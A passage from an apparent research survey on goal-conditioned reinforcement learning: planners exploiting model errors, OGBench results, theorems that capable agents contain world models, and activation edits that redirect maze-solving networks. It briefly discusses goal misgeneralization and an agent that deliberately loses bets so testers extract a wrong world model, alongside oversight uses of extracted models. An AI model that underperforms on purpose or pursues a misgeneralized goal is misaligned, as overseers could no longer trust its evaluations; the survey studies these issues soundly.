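The new data helped on only one task, which is surprising if the main problem was too little data from the places the planner visited. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions changed too erratically with small changes in the actions, which made the gradient an unreliable guide for planning. Adversarial training smoothed the predictions, and gradient planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time. But the training targets are not the true results of the altered actions, so this training makes the model less sensitive without adding facts about the environment. Adversarial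 changes that are too large make performance worse.

Tian and colleagues checked each plan for consistency without changing the world model. A small extra network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the actions that would lead from one to the other. If these differ from the planned actions, the plan receives a penalty. On the Wall task, this raised success after a full search from 39% to 76%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where they measured it. Penalizing disagreement among five models instead gave 61% success on Wall, and stopping the search at its best round gave 56%.

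The check was less useful where there was little exploitation to prevent. Success fell from 100% to 92%, from 86% to 80% and from 67% to 52% for three of the planners that had rarely lost a solved problem. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how often a planner loses solved problems. Ordinary test scores can hide these losses. For example, the published test on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent replan, and the unmodified planner succeeds 88% of the time.

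### Caution and new goals

A penalty on uncertainty favours behaviour that resembles the data. If the data come from an agent that pursued an old goal, the penalty also favours the old goal.

Suppose the agent in the three-exit maze knows the left exit well and has little data about the bottom one. The user changes the reward to "both equally". The planner predicts 0.9 for going left, with no uncertainty, and 1.44 for going down, with a total uncertainty of 1. It goes down only if 1.44 − λ is more than 0.9, so λ must be below 0.54. With a stronger penalty, the agent goes left and misses out on 0.54 of reward if the prediction for the bottom exit is right. If that exit is empty, an agent with a weaker penalty goes down and gets 0.9 less than it would have by going left. Going down has the higher expected reward if the prediction has more than a 62.5% chance of being right, but an agent without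 data about that exit cannot reliably estimate this chance.

MOPO's guarantee has the same trade-off. It is strong when the best policy for the new goal stays close to the recorded data, but may be almost worthless otherwise. The ant and cheetah experiments show that a moderate penalty can allow new behaviour, since both agents did better than any recorded run. However, both new goals were close to running forward.

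Exploration can remove the conflict if the agent can explore safely before it receives its goal. Plan2Explore seeks out the uncertainty that MOPO and MOReL avoid. In the maze, a single visit to the bottom exit would resolve the agent's uncertainty about it.

### A better model with the wrong reward

These defences make a planner's predictions more reliable, which helps only if the reward is right. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses a planner that learns both its transition model and its reward model. A better transition model would probably make the agent fail less often through incompetence. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

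The argument is based on how such a planner works, not on an experiment. It applies even to a planner with an ensemble, because networks that learned the same wrong reward from the same data will all predict that reward.

Suppose a planner has learned a reward for leaving the maze by the left exit, where the apple always was, and someone then moves the apple to the right exit. If its transition model is perfect, the agent leaves by the left exit every time, whereas an unreliable model may lead it to take a wrong turn and find the apple by accident.

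## How far skills carry over when the goal is changed

The designs described so far differ in which new goals they accept and in how well they pursue them. A fair comparison gives several agents the same data and the same change of goal. It also has to separate four changes that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose an agent has learned about the three-exit maze from recorded walks:

- A familiar goal is of the trained kind and in known territory. The record contains walks from the centre to the right exit, and the user asks for the right exit.
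- A joined route needs pieces of different runs. The user asks an agent in the left corridor for the right exit, but no single recorded walk covers that whole trip.
- A new kind of reward asks for something other than reaching a place, such as keeping away from the left exit.
- New surroundings combine a new goal with a changed layout or changed dynamics, such as a blocked corridor. This goes beyond a goal swap.

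### Familiar goals

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods that learn to reach goals from fixed records without rewards. Its 85 datasets cover simulated robots in mazes, robot arms and a drawing game. Each task has five test goals, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

The table gives scores for a simulated four-legged "ant" in a large maze. In the long runs, a skilled but noisy policy steered the ant to one random goal after another. Each short run spans at most four maze cells. In the exploration data, the ant changed direction at random every 10 steps and its actions were very noisy.

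| Method | What it learns | Long runs | Short runs | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | To imitate relabeled runs | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| GCIVL | Values of states | 16% | 18% | 10% |
| GCIQL | Values of actions | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| QRL | A distance that obeys the triangle inequality | 75% | 18% | 0% |
| CRL | Values, by contrastive learning | 83% | 11% | 0% |
| HIQL | GCIVL's values, with one policy that picks subgoals and another that reaches them | 91% | 67% | 4% |

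With long runs, the best methods reached most of the goals, but distant goals remained difficult. In a maze twice as large, HIQL scored 65% and no other method scored above 16%. The ranking also depended on the task. On a puzzle where a robot arm presses buttons in a 3×3 grid, GCIQL scored 95% and HIQL 12%.

Testing on a single goal can give a misleading comparison of methods. On an older dataset for the same ant maze, with one fixed start and goal, GCIQL scored 64% and QRL scored 37%. Over the five goals in OGBench, GCIQL scored 34% and QRL scored 75%. The training data also differed, so the choice of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

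Scores also fall when outcomes depend on chance. Park and colleagues built a maze of the same size with teleporters that sometimes lead to a dead end. In this maze, HIQL's score fell from 91% to 42%, and CRL's fell from 83% to 53%. They attribute HIQL's larger drop to overestimating actions that succeed by luck, the same bias that hindsight relabeling can cause.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, used a much easier task, in which a point moves between two rooms joined by a door. They compared four goal-conditioned methods with two others:

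- HILP arranges states in a learned space so that the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. It then trains a policy to move in any requested direction in that space.
- PLDM is an image-goal planner, like DINO-WM.

With 3 million transitions of good data, all six methods succeeded at least 80% of the time. HILP scored 100%, and PLDM scored lowest. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM benefits less from skilled runs because it learns the dynamics rather than a policy.

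### Routes that join different runs

Sobal and colleagues then trained the agents on the same amount of data but with no runs through the door. Success rates fell from 86–96% to 8–26% for the goal-conditioned methods and from 80% to 34% for PLDM, while HILP stayed at 100%. The goal-conditioned policies had trained only on pairs of a state and a goal from the same run, so they had never received a goal in the other room. This experiment also removed all examples of crossing between rooms, so it tests more than whether agents can join parts of different runs.

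A cleaner test shortened the runs in the training data. Some trips between the rooms take about 90 steps, but in one dataset each run lasted only 16. The goal-conditioned methods failed again, and taking their training goals from other runs did not help. HILP and PLDM still worked with the short runs.

Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) study this problem in goal-conditioned imitation in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*. Combinatorial generalization means reaching a goal from a given start when the training runs together cover every part of the route but no single run covers all of it. They define the generalization gap as the difference between an agent's success on these start-goal pairs and its success on pairs whose start and goal come from the same run.

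One remedy also trains the network to predict its own representation of a later state in the run. States close in time then get similar representations. For a distant goal, the policy therefore receives an input similar to the one for a waypoint that it already knows how to reach.

This raised the average score on eight OGBench tasks from 26% to 35%. For the ant in the large maze with short runs, the score rose from 3% to 19%. Success still fell when the goal was more than four cells away, the longest distance in any training run. The agent still could not reach the farthest goals in the giant maze.

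Lawson and colleagues compared only methods without subgoals, which left out the strongest competitor, HIQL. It scored 67% on the same ant task because each of its subgoals can lie within the range of a recorded run. *MSPR* (2026) also found HIQL best on all five short-run tasks it tested. However, HIQL scored only 2% with short runs in the giant ant maze.

Subgoals are not the only solution. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) present DCRL, which learns the values of long routes from those of shorter ones. If a goal n steps away has the value γⁿ, then for any state w on the route from s to g:

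V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

With a discount of 0.9, a two-step stretch has a value of 0.81 and a three-step stretch has a value of 0.73. Their product is 0.59, or 0.9⁵, which is the value of the full five-step route. Multiplying values this way works only if the dynamics are deterministic. DCRL repeatedly splits each recorded route in half and trains on the shortest pieces first. A route of 1,024 steps then depends on a chain of 10 estimates, instead of about 1,000 with one-step Bellman updates, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

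A second part of the training joins different runs by raising an estimate when another run has a shorter route. Without it, average success on ten tasks fell from 68% to 45%. On the five hardest long tasks, DCRL averaged 64%, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. DCRL got a humanoid through the giant maze 93% of the time but scored only 5% on arranging eight cubes, where a hierarchical method did best with 15%.

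### A reward of a new kind

Goal-conditioned policies whose input can only specify a state to reach cannot be given the goal of escaping a chaser, so Sobal and colleagues tested only HILP and PLDM on this task. They reused the networks they had already trained on good data. PLDM searched for actions that increased the predicted distance to the chaser, and HILP moved in the direction opposite to the chaser.

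PLDM escaped more often and kept farther away, even though HILP had been better at reaching goals. Success on the kind of goal the agents were trained for therefore did not predict which would do better on the new task. Avoiding a place is still similar to reaching one, since each agent only had to reverse a sign. The 2023 comparison of zero-shot methods covered a wider range of rewards but did not include a planner.

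### New surroundings

Sobal and colleagues generated small mazes with randomly placed walls and showed the agents an image of each layout. They trained the agents on 5 to 40 layouts, always with a million transitions in total, and tested them on new ones. PLDM succeeded reliably with only five training layouts. The other methods failed, especially when the new layout differed greatly from those in training. Every method had succeeded at least 97% of the time on a single fixed maze, so all of them could learn to navigate.

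A likely reason is that walls block movement the same way in every maze, but the best route differs. A world model only has to learn how walls work, and the planner then finds the route. PLDM's network may also have helped, because in this test it represented the maze as a spatial map and updated that map with small local filters, which apply the same rule everywhere. Planning may not account for the whole advantage.

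Policies can also transfer better if they receive less information about the layout. In *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026) give the example of a robot that learns to move a kettle while the microwave door is closed and may then fail when the door is open. They modify HILP so that its policy receives only the features of a state that determine what the agent's actions do there. After training on a single maze, their agent did better in new mazes than existing offline goal-conditioned methods, but it still needed a planner or a second policy to combine its skills into a route.

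An agent may not be able to observe changes in dynamics directly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* trains agents on simulated robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tests them at the usual values and at twice those values. It gives the agents a memory of recent observations so they can infer how the robot now responds.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What a user can change without training | What other changes require | Typical failure | Computing cost when acting |
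|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned policy | The state or place to reach | Retraining the policy and values | Misses goals that are unfamiliar or farther away than any training run went | One network pass per step |
| Successor features with GPI | The weights on known features | New features, or new predictions if the dynamics change | Falls back on old behaviour | One pass per stored policy at each step |
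| Forward-backward representation | Almost any reward function | Retraining both networks if the dynamics change | Blurs fine detail, or computes the wrong z | One calculation of z per reward, then one pass per step |
| Return-conditioned policy | The amount of reward | Relabeling the data and retraining for another kind of reward | Imitates lucky runs | One pass per step |
| Policy trained inside a world model | Nothing, unless the policy has a task input | A new reward predictor, policy and value function | Fails if the model's data came only from the old goal | One pass per step |
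| Planner that searches its model | Any reward it can compute from predicted states | A new reward predictor, and new values if it uses them | Exploits model errors, or misses rewards beyond its horizon | Often thousands of simulated plans per step |

Sobal and colleagues measured the difference in computing cost. An episode of 200 steps took 13.4 seconds with PLDM and 0.12 seconds with GCIQL.

### Does coverage of the data explain the results?

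These results may arise because the range of situations in the data matters more than the agent's design. The best evidence comes from an OGBench task in which a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down elsewhere. When Park and colleagues removed the random noise from the expert's actions in the training data, success fell from 99% to 6%. An expert that never makes a mistake visits few states, so the data contains little about how to recover from mistakes. Park and colleagues conclude that people collecting such data may need to give coverage much more weight than skill.

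However, covering the maze is not enough. The ant's exploration data covered it widely, but no method scored above 10% on that data. HIQL scored 4%, compared with 91% on data from long, purposeful runs.

Coverage also cannot explain why methods differ on the same data. Jeon and Lee compared 14 methods on datasets of 100 million to a billion transitions, and average scores ranged from 0% to 64%. When they made DCRL learn long routes before short ones, using the same data and network, its success rate in the giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%.

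Other studies changed the training method and kept the data fixed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a maze dataset with no leftward moves. A forward-backward agent overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither of two goals. A version that lowers its value estimates for actions absent from the data reached both. Bendib and colleagues also raised scores without new data by drawing training tasks from recorded behaviour.

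Most of this evidence is about how agents learn, not their network architecture. Comparing GCIVL with HIQL comes closer to isolating architecture, because both use the same kind of value function but HIQL has separate policies for choosing subgoals and reaching them. With short runs in the large ant maze, GCIVL scored 18% and HIQL 67%.

An agent's design determines how much of the available data it can use for a new goal. Missing data also limits what the agent can learn, though not strictly, since HILP reliably went through a door that no recorded run had crossed.

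### What the benchmarks leave out

All the tests in OGBench are simulated, and each goal is a complete state of the environment. In practice, the goal is usually a position, a pose or an arrangement of objects, although the drawing game uses target pictures. Few of these tests require an agent to trade one outcome against another, as "both equally" does in the three-exit maze. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple navigation and that their findings may not carry over to physical robots.

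Success rates also don't show how an agent fails. An ant that falls over gets the same score as one that walks efficiently to the wrong place, although only the second could be a case of goal misgeneralization. To tell these failures apart, a benchmark would have to record where unsuccessful agents end up.

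## What a competent goal-conditioned agent must know about its world

Designers build a world model into a planner but not into a goal-conditioned policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that succeeds at enough different multi-step goals must have one anyway. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities. Such an agent therefore cannot do what the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for in 1991, which was to use the world as its own model instead of building a representation of it.

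### The theorem

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the exact state and can get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy that may use its memory of what has happened so far.

A sub-goal requires one of a set of acceptable states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to judge which course is more likely to succeed.

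The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If δ is 0.2, the agent achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least 80% of the highest achievable probability. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture.

Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For n above 1 and δ below 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with an error of at most:

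|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### How choices reveal a probability

The proof turns each transition into a bet. In the three-exit maze, suppose the floor at the centre is slippery, so moving left takes the agent into the left corridor 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it at the centre. The theorem does not allow states the agent can never leave, so suppose also that the agent returns to the centre after reaching an exit.

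The tester asks the agent to move left from the centre ten times and offers it two ways to succeed. It can move right at the start and then enter the left corridor at most k times in the ten tries, or move down at the start and then enter it more than k times. The agent can always get back to the centre and has no deadline, so only the slippery floor affects its chances:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best choice |
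|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A perfect agent switches to "at most" at k = 7. Dividing this k by the number of tries gives an estimate of 7/10. All probabilities from about 0.64 to 0.74 would produce the same switch, so ten tries are too few to tell them apart.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. With a δ of 0.5, it may take the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. So it could first choose "at most" at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

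Each try uses two sub-goals, one for moving left from the centre and one for the result. With the first move, ten tries make a goal of depth 21, and a hundred tries make one of depth 201. For P = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 21 | Depth 201 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate on the longer goals therefore reveals as much as a perfect agent does on the shorter ones. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent need not know whether the event happens once in a hundred tries or almost never.

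### The extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average errors were:

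| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For comparison, five equally likely results would each have a probability of 0.2. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly helped, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned.

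Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that requires only a low average failure rate, which helps explain this result.

Each agent in this experiment learned an explicit world model and planned with it, although the extraction procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model that the researchers had built into the agent, but it does not test whether a network without a planner acquires one.

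### Goals that require little knowledge

An agent that optimizes only for the next step needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. They show only which action is most likely to bring about a given result. If the agent moves left to reach the left corridor, the chance of success might be 90% for moving left and 10% for moving right, or 2% and 1%.

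In practice, many agents receive a goal between these cases, which is to reach a single place eventually. This goal has depth 1, so the theorem's bound is useless. Without a deadline, the goal also requires no knowledge of the environment, because an agent that moves at random is certain to reach any destination eventually if every state is reachable from every other. Discounting pushes real agents to learn efficient routes, but the theorem does not cover discounted goals.

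Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the theorem's class of goals feels unnatural. Few users would ask a robot to attempt one move a hundred times and count the successes. Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only n goals for each transition, not every goal of depth n, and expect other sets of simple tasks to work too. Until someone finds such sets among the tasks people give agents, the theorem applies to a more demanding kind of competence than most benchmarks measure.

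The theorem also concerns new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a button opens a door and lights a lamp in the same step. An agent can achieve any goal involving the door and the lamp without knowing whether the door switches on the lamp or the lamp opens the door. That knowledge matters if someone disconnects the two. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents must learn causal relations of this kind if they keep one goal while their environment changes in many ways. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

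### Randomized agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and to agents that cannot see the full state.

The extension to agents that can choose at random requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. For P = 0.7, a hundred tries and a δ of 0.4, the error can be up to 0.11, compared with 0.06 for a deterministic agent.

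The extension to hidden states implies, oddly, that an agent must know the transition probabilities to do well even if every state looks the same to it and it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill at navigation. The agent can wander at random until it has made enough tries, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Its only real decision is which bet to take at the start.

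This happens because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the hidden dynamics. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, approach hidden states differently, by letting the tester reset the environment and probe the agent repeatedly. They show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

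Nayebi proves a related result about memory. Suppose the maze's three corridors look identical and the agent has to bet on whether the next step will bring water. An agent that does not remember which way it turned will make the same bet in the left and right corridors, and will be wrong in one of them. An agent that rarely loses such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

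Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The two options in the ten-try bet cover all 1,024 orders of success and failure, but a simpler bet compares just two sequences, such as a run of successes and a run of failures. With P = 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.34 and a single failure has a probability of 0.30, so a perfect agent bets on the successes. Four in a row have a probability of only 0.24, so it switches to the failure. This switch shows that P is between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the ten-try bet gave, with goals no deeper than 9. As depth increases, the error with these goals shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

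### Policy, goal and model

Richens and colleagues present their result as the third side of a triangle. Planning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, are the other two:

| Method | Given | Inferred | In the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Model and goal | Policy | The apple is on the left and the agent should get it, so it should go left |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Model and policy | Goal | The apple is on the left and the agent goes left, so it may want the apple |
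| Model extraction | Goal and policy | Model | The agent is trying to get the apple and goes left, so the apple may be on the left |

Inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments. Similarly, extracting an agent's world model from its behaviour requires observing it under several goals.

Richens and colleagues suggest using world models extracted from agents for safety. Some proposals for overseeing AI systems need an accurate model of the environment, which may be hard to build when a capable agent knows more than its overseers. A model extracted from the agent could meet this need, and it would become more accurate as the agent became more capable.

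Extraction assumes that the agent pursues the goal it was given. An agent that knows the slippery floor perfectly but always tries to lose the bet would choose "at most k" even for the smallest k, and the procedure would estimate the probability of entering the left corridor as close to 0 when it is actually 0.7. The theorem excludes this agent because its failure rate is too high, but a tester who does not already know the environment cannot measure that rate. A surprising estimate could therefore mean that the agent is ignorant, that it has a different goal, or that the tester was wrong about the world.

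Richens and colleagues also offer a version of their result that recovers the agent's beliefs. It assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, which may be wrong. It still requires the agent to be pursuing the goal it was given.

### Information without a separate part

The recovered model is inferred from the agent's behaviour across many goals and need not correspond to any component inside the agent. Richens and colleagues state that their proof does not show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. Evidence that a network trained without a planner has learned to plan has to come from examining its internals.

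An agent can meet the theorem's conditions and still fail a goal-swap test on goals outside the tested set. For the ten-try bets in the maze, for example, an agent could store a lookup table of eleven answers, one for each k from 0 to 10. A tester could recover an estimate of 0.7 from these answers, and a planner could then use that estimate for a new goal. The agent itself could not use it this way, because its table has no answers for other goals.

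One argument for the stronger reading is that real networks are too small to store every answer. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network that handles many of them would probably have to store something more compact, such as the probabilities themselves. This is plausible, but it is an argument about efficiency and not part of the proof.

An agent that stores its knowledge compactly also need not store it separately from its plans. In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022), Alex Flint argues that if an agent forms a world model and then a plan, both by gradient descent, another agent could do the same job without explicitly forming the model. It would start with a plan and repeatedly sample many possible world models. Flint accepts that this would generally take more computation. The discussion leaves open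 whether the most efficient agent would have to keep modelling and planning separate.

Nayebi's "informational modularity" result shows that when an agent is tested on several separate blocks of tasks, its memory must preserve the distinctions that each block requires. The result doesn't determine how the memory arranges those distinctions, so a single list of numbers could hold them all mixed together. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. For example, the planner trained only on apples confused the water exit with an empty one.

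These theorems all assume an agent that takes its goal as an input, so they cannot show that a network trained for one purpose develops a separate representation of its goal.

Harwood and colleagues study the single-goal case. They start by treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely, then calculate how much they would learn about the environment from seeing the optimal policy for one known reward function. In an environment with n states and m actions, they would learn exactly n log₂ m bits from the optimal policy for any reward function that gives at least two states different rewards. The result covers deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

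With 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. Writing down the policy, a list of 20 choices among five actions, also takes about 46 bits. Every choice therefore gives information about the environment, but the list holds only a small part of what an agent would need for other goals. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information takes inside the agent.

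## Goal representations in networks trained without a goal input

The theorems about capable agents do not establish what form an agent's knowledge takes inside it. To find out whether an ordinary network develops a goal slot during training, researchers have to examine and edit its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each observation. Editing activations leaves the learned parameters unchanged, so if an edit changes what the agent pursues, it is a goal swap.

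### What would count as a learned goal slot

A designer who builds a goal slot knows where it is and what it accepts. A learned one would have to meet three conditions:

- Some activations represent the agent's current target, and an experimenter can edit them.
- Edits can send the agent to any target it is able to reach, including ones it never pursued in training.
- The agent is as competent at reaching the new target as it was at reaching the old one.

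Researchers often look for a target in a network's activations with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from them. A successful probe is not enough to show that the network uses the target, since it may succeed only because the observation already makes the next target obvious. Editing the activations is a stronger test. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), changing a feature that causes behaviour should change that behaviour predictably, but an edit that improves one behaviour may also make the network less coherent or disturb something else.

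Experiments that edit a network's activations also need a control. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added a pattern associated with a chosen action to a language model's activations. This moved the agent to that action in 3.6% of cases, but so did a random pattern of the same size.

The size of an edit also matters. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), the edits that changed two language models' answers were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change in activations between the two tasks, and edits of natural size did little. A large edit can therefore force an output without using the mechanism that normally produces it.

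### The cheese-seeking network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes fetches it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

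Whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner depends on the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two diverge, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Only the number of steps would matter to an agent that maximized its discounted reward.

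About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 whose high values follow the cheese when it moves. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but also something else.

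The contrast is weaker over the maze as a whole. Across every square of 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, both figures were between 0.5% and 0.6%. Mini and colleagues point out that such an average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few important ones.

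Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value by hand could also steer the agent. The activation was at the point in one channel that corresponds to a chosen square, and the agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it. In 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.65 with one channel edited and 0.70 with all 11. With a 0.65 chance of the right move at each step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive after some detours. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also represent the cheese's position.

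The edits were least effective for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. A goal-conditioned policy can also fail on unfamiliar positions, but here the old goal was still competing with the new one. The cheese network meets the first condition but only partly meets the other two.

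### A belief or a motive

These edits may change where the network represents the cheese to be without changing its tendency to pursue it. Readers of the study raised this objection soon after the first results appeared. Moving real cheese changes where an agent should believe the cheese is, so channels that track the cheese could simply encode that belief.

Suppose an agent in the three-exit maze has learned to fetch apples from whichever exit has them. An experimenter edits its activations so that it represents the apple as being at the right-hand exit, where the water is. The agent goes right and collects the water, as it would if its goal were "water only". To test whether the edit changed the agent's goal or only its representation of the apple's location, the experimenter can move the water to the left-hand exit and keep the edit. An agent whose goal was water would go left, but this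 one would still go right.

A second set of edits by Mini and colleagues supports the belief reading. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent moved made it much less likely to head for the cheese. In many mazes, the agent behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, although it might be expected to increase it if the vector represented a motive. A stronger signal that the cheese is there would not change the behavior of an agent that already detects it.

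The belief reading does not explain why, in a few mazes, subtracting the vector had a different effect from hiding the cheese. The researchers also built a "top-right vector" from the difference between a maze with a path to the extreme corner and the original maze. Adding it drew the agent further into the corner, and they suggest it raises the priority of going there. But this vector comes from a change in the maze's layout, so it could also be a false signal that the corner is accessible.

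In reply to the objection, one of the researchers argued that changing where an agent locates the cheese is part of redirecting its cheese-seeking, since any motive must consist of simpler computations that are not themselves motives. This argument is fair for a network that does little with the cheese's position except walk towards it. In an agent that makes more complicated plans, the same false belief could lead to very different behaviour, depending on the plan. A false belief about one object also can't represent a preference such as wanting two objects equally.

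The same ambiguity arises in agents that do receive their goal as an input, such as the contrastive learning agents in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025). The researchers changed the agent's learned representation of one patch of the environment to match that of the goal. The agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it later reached the true goal. Its goal input had not changed, so an edit elsewhere in an agent can redirect it.

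### A network that collects keys in order

The cheese network had only one kind of object to find. A 2026 study examined a network trained on Heist, a game in which the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks, and then takes a gem. This network was smaller than the cheese network, with five convolutional layers, and played almost perfectly.

The researchers first placed different objects at the end of the same corridor and compared the network's activations as the agent approached. Unlike the cheese network, this one had no channels reserved for particular objects. The same channels followed nearly the same pattern over time for every object, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, but their activation levels differed between objects. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations using a larger set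 of mostly inactive features, but did not find a separate feature for each object.

If the level encodes the target, raising or lowering all the activations together should change it. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of the four objects. They added the same constant to every activation in one layer:

| Layer edited | Constant added | Result |
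|---|---|---|
| None | None | Blue key first in 93% of runs |
| Late layer | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| Late layer | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| Second layer | +0.3 | Red key in 75% |
| Second layer | +0.4 | Gem in 12% |

After edits to the first layer, the agent reached the gem in up to 50% of runs. It could still navigate after most of these edits, although it more often collected nothing when the constant was extreme. The constant is the same everywhere, so it cannot mark a false position for an object, as the cheese edits may have done.

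The intervention may still create a different kind of false belief. In this network, strongly negative activations mark areas the agent has not yet visited, and they rise towards zero as the agent collects items. One channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 during an episode. Adding a positive constant therefore imitates a later stage of the game, and the agent goes for the green key as it would if it already had the blue one. The researchers could not explain why a negative constant leads the agent to the red key.

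In another edit, the researchers set activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went into the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. They then shuffled the objects and found that editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an arm, whatever it contained.

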